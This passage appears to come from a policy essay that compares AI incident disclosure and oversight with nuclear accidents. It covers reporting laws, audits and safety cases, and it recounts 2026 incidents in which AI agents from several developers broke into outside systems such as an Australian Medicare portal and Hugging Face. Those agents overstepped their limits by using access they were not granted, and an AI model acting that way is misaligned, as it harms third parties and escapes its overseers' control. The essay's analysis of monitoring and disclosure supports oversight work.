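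They also go too far in suggesting that China can't learn from accidents. Its coal mines have become much safer, even allowing for concealed deaths, and it suspended approvals of new reactors after Fukushima.

### Private companies and Chinese institutions

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that the riskiest systems are not Chinese, and answered that a Chinese developer could steal, copy or adapt an advanced model and strip out its safety features. If they are right, the danger from China depends partly on how well American companies guard their models.

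The theories of political survival have little direct application to these companies. A chief executive answers to a few directors and large investors, who gain if a product succeeds and bear only a small part of the harm if it causes an accident. Such a company is fairly similar to the lobbies Olson described, which can profit from a policy even when society loses far more. Elections improve the company's safety only if a government regulates it, and voters have little reason to demand rules against an accident that hasn't happened.

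A more hostile reply is that warnings about China make American AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use the idea of an arms race to discard the safety thresholds of the nuclear era, and it cites Drexel and Kelley among those who present AI as a contest with China. The criticism is a little unfair to their 2023 article, which urged American companies to strengthen their own safety work. It applies better to *Promethean Rivalry*, which advises the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. A race creates deadlines, and managers facing deadlines overrode objections before both the R-16 explosion and the loss of Challenger.

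China also has people and institutions concerned with AI safety. The leading figures in its AI safety institute, CnAISDA, include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the State Council adviser Xue Lan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They are influential, but they are advisers and scholars rather than regulators.

Kelley asked whether China's international statements on AI were "all for show". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of the warnings are speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences and are not promoted abroad, so foreigners are unlikely to be the main target. It acknowledges that some scientists may speak up for the sake of their reputations. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media sources and found credible summaries of Western warnings,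 though the coverage often avoided discussing party control. Information about AI therefore circulates more freely in China than criticism of those in power, and an accident would test how openly people could make such criticism.

Official concern about AI safety in China also varies with circumstances. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) reports that safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but remained tied to technological competition. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) finds that policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how China judges its technology and its economy. China's present rules are therefore an uncertain guide to what it would do if it thought it was losing the AI race.

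### What developers have to report

Several governments now require reports of AI or cybersecurity incidents, but the duties differ in who must report and how soon.

| Place | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
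| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China | The operator of the affected network | 1 to 4 hours for more serious incidents | November 2025 |

China has the shortest reporting deadline, but the duty to report comes from general cybersecurity rules and falls on the victim of an incident. If an AI system broke into a network and nobody there noticed, the network's operator would have nothing to report.

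California's law requires developers to report incidents but defines them narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes some files would probably not qualify. The EU's code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, although it seems to be aimed mainly at the theft of models.

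All of these reports go to officials. California will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. The rules could therefore inform governments much sooner without shortening the delay in public disclosure.

The penalties may also be too small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and that if an outsider exposed it the company would lose the same $10 million and pay the fine. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above

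10 / (10 + 1) = 91%.

If the chance were only 20%, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make disclosure worthwhile. Alternatively, legal protection could lower the cost of disclosure. If it cut that cost to $2 million, the company would do better to report whenever the chance of exposure was above 2/11, or about 18%. Lowering the cost matters because fear of lawsuits and stricter rules also discouraged reactor manufacturers and TEPCO from admitting problems.

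### How the incidents of 2026 came out

The best-documented case involves an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent at OpenAI was researching public medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

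Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

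| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, unless OpenAI found the breach before recording it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, after the first day or two, Australian officials |

More than half of the 97-day delay may therefore have come from poor monitoring. A 72-hour reporting rule could have shortened the delay by nearly four weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. The Australian agency had not detected it either. OpenAI's silence is harder to excuse because, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the breach then.

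From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face started the disclosure by announcing the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then moved quickly, tracing the attack to its own agents on 20 July and saying so publicly the next day. On 26 August it published a technical report, alongside reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

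Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to check its records or publish what it had found. Google confirmed only in September, after a press report, that one of its models had entered the systems of three companies in May. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth major developer to admit such a breach in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

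| Incident | Earlier warning | Who knew of it | Who investigated | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | None established | Uncertain | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| Google, May | Possibly Anthropic's breaches | Uncertain | Google, as far as is known | About 4 months |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June | Anthropic's and Google's breaches | Uncertain | OpenAI and the Australian government | 14 weeks |
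| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | All the earlier breaches | Uncertain; OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach only by August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | 10 days for OpenAI's role, about 6 weeks for detailed reports |

At least three precursor events occurred before the attack on Hugging Face, and none was public. Similarly, after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse, the people who most needed a warning did not get it. The companies still disclosed incidents far sooner than the Soviet Union did, but keeping a minor break-in secret for four months is also much less serious than hiding an exploded waste tank for 32 years.

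All of the incidents came from American developers, but that doesn't show that Chinese companies behave better or worse. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet. The American list may also be incomplete. An AI break-in leaves no contaminated land for a foreign biologist to identify, and the best evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

### Who gets to investigate

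METR called its work on Hugging Face an independent investigation, but it lacked the subpoena power that the Kemeny Commission had after Three Mile Island, so it needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the records. Its report gave the public more than OpenAI's own account, though less than a public inquiry could have.

The Australian government investigated the Medicare breach through a rapid review by several departments and agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that these included Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government published 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Under the definitions used for nuclear accidents, the review was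 an internal commission, which a democracy chose even though the breach involved a civilian website.

Parliament made up for some of this. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and ministers released almost 100 pages of it in November. An OpenAI executive also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

According to HeadTopics, police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the breach broke no current law, but Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, told Cyprus Mail that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion.

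Until Australia passes new legislation, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator that can fine companies. The review also recommended legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are more common than accidents. Companies are more likely to report them if they don't expect punishment.

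### Evaluators, audits and safety cases

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The closest counterparts in nuclear power are the resident inspectors whom the American regulator stationed at every plant after Three Mile Island.

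An evaluator embedded in an AI company would need to take part in important decisions and be free to report concerns outside the company, because being on site is not enough. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid, and the call before the Challenger launch included no safety officer. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave.

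Illinois has chosen to require audits, which are harder for a company to avoid, but their value depends on what the auditor examines. An AI auditor who reads only a developer's policies, like the inspector at Three Mile Island who examined no equipment, could miss an agent that has left its test environment. Searching a sample of the logs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach, would be more useful.

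On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The nuclear industry's experience with INPO suggests that a voluntary system can work, but INPO is backed by a regulator with legal powers.

AI companies may share one of the motives that made INPO work, the fear that one company's accident will hurt them all. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that a single disaster could turn the public against AI. It cites an estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors the year before. Fear of a shared backlash can give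 companies a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

Some safety researchers want developers to produce a safety case before they train a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear plants already need one. The main attraction is that the developer has to show the system is safe, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

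A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. Soviet regulators approved Chernobyl's safety report although the design broke their own rules. An AI developer writing a safety case before training would also not yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. The safety case could still set out the planned monitoring and what result would make the developer stop.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

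Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with an agreed standard, as the Shteynberg commission did with the RBMK. AI developers have no settled design standard, so auditors often have to judge a company against its own rules. A model also learns much of its behaviour in training, and nobody can determine that behaviour from the model's design. Models change within months, whereas engineers could study RBMKs of much the same design for decades.

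AI systems can be copied. The Soviet Union could modify its remaining RBMKs because it knew where each one was, but a developer can't recall a model that has been stolen or released for anyone to download. This weakens any comparison between regimes, because a model built in a democracy could cause an accident in an autocracy, or the reverse. Copying also complicates disclosure. Telling operators about the RBMK's control rods would have made reactors safer, but the technical details of an AI break-in could help someone repeat it. A government may have a good reason to withhold those details, but not the date of an incident or the name of the company responsible.

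Distance offers little protection either. Planners can build a reactor far from a capital, but an AI agent running in one country can reach a computer in another within seconds, as Australia found. There is no area to evacuate, and there is no equivalent of the Swedish radiation monitors that would reliably alert neighbouring countries.

For the same reason, leaders can't easily shield their supporters. If an AI catastrophe could reach the ruling coalition, autocrats have a stronger incentive to prevent it than they had to protect villagers near Mayak. This is a problem for the part of Drexel and Kelley's argument that concerns incentives. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, as one would expect if their leaders felt exposed.

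The incentive works only if leaders believe in the danger and hear about it in time. Marshal Nedelin was not cautious at the R-16's launch pad, even though he was exposed to the danger himself. And if an official hides a failed safety test, even a leader who fears an accident may not learn of the risk. Drexel and Kelley's argument about information is therefore stronger than their argument about incentives.

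Direct contact between specialists might help a little. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe discussing the loss of control over AI with Chinese counterparts during a visit to China. Such talks can spread knowledge of a danger that both countries recognise, but they are unlikely to uncover an incident that a company or government has decided to hide.
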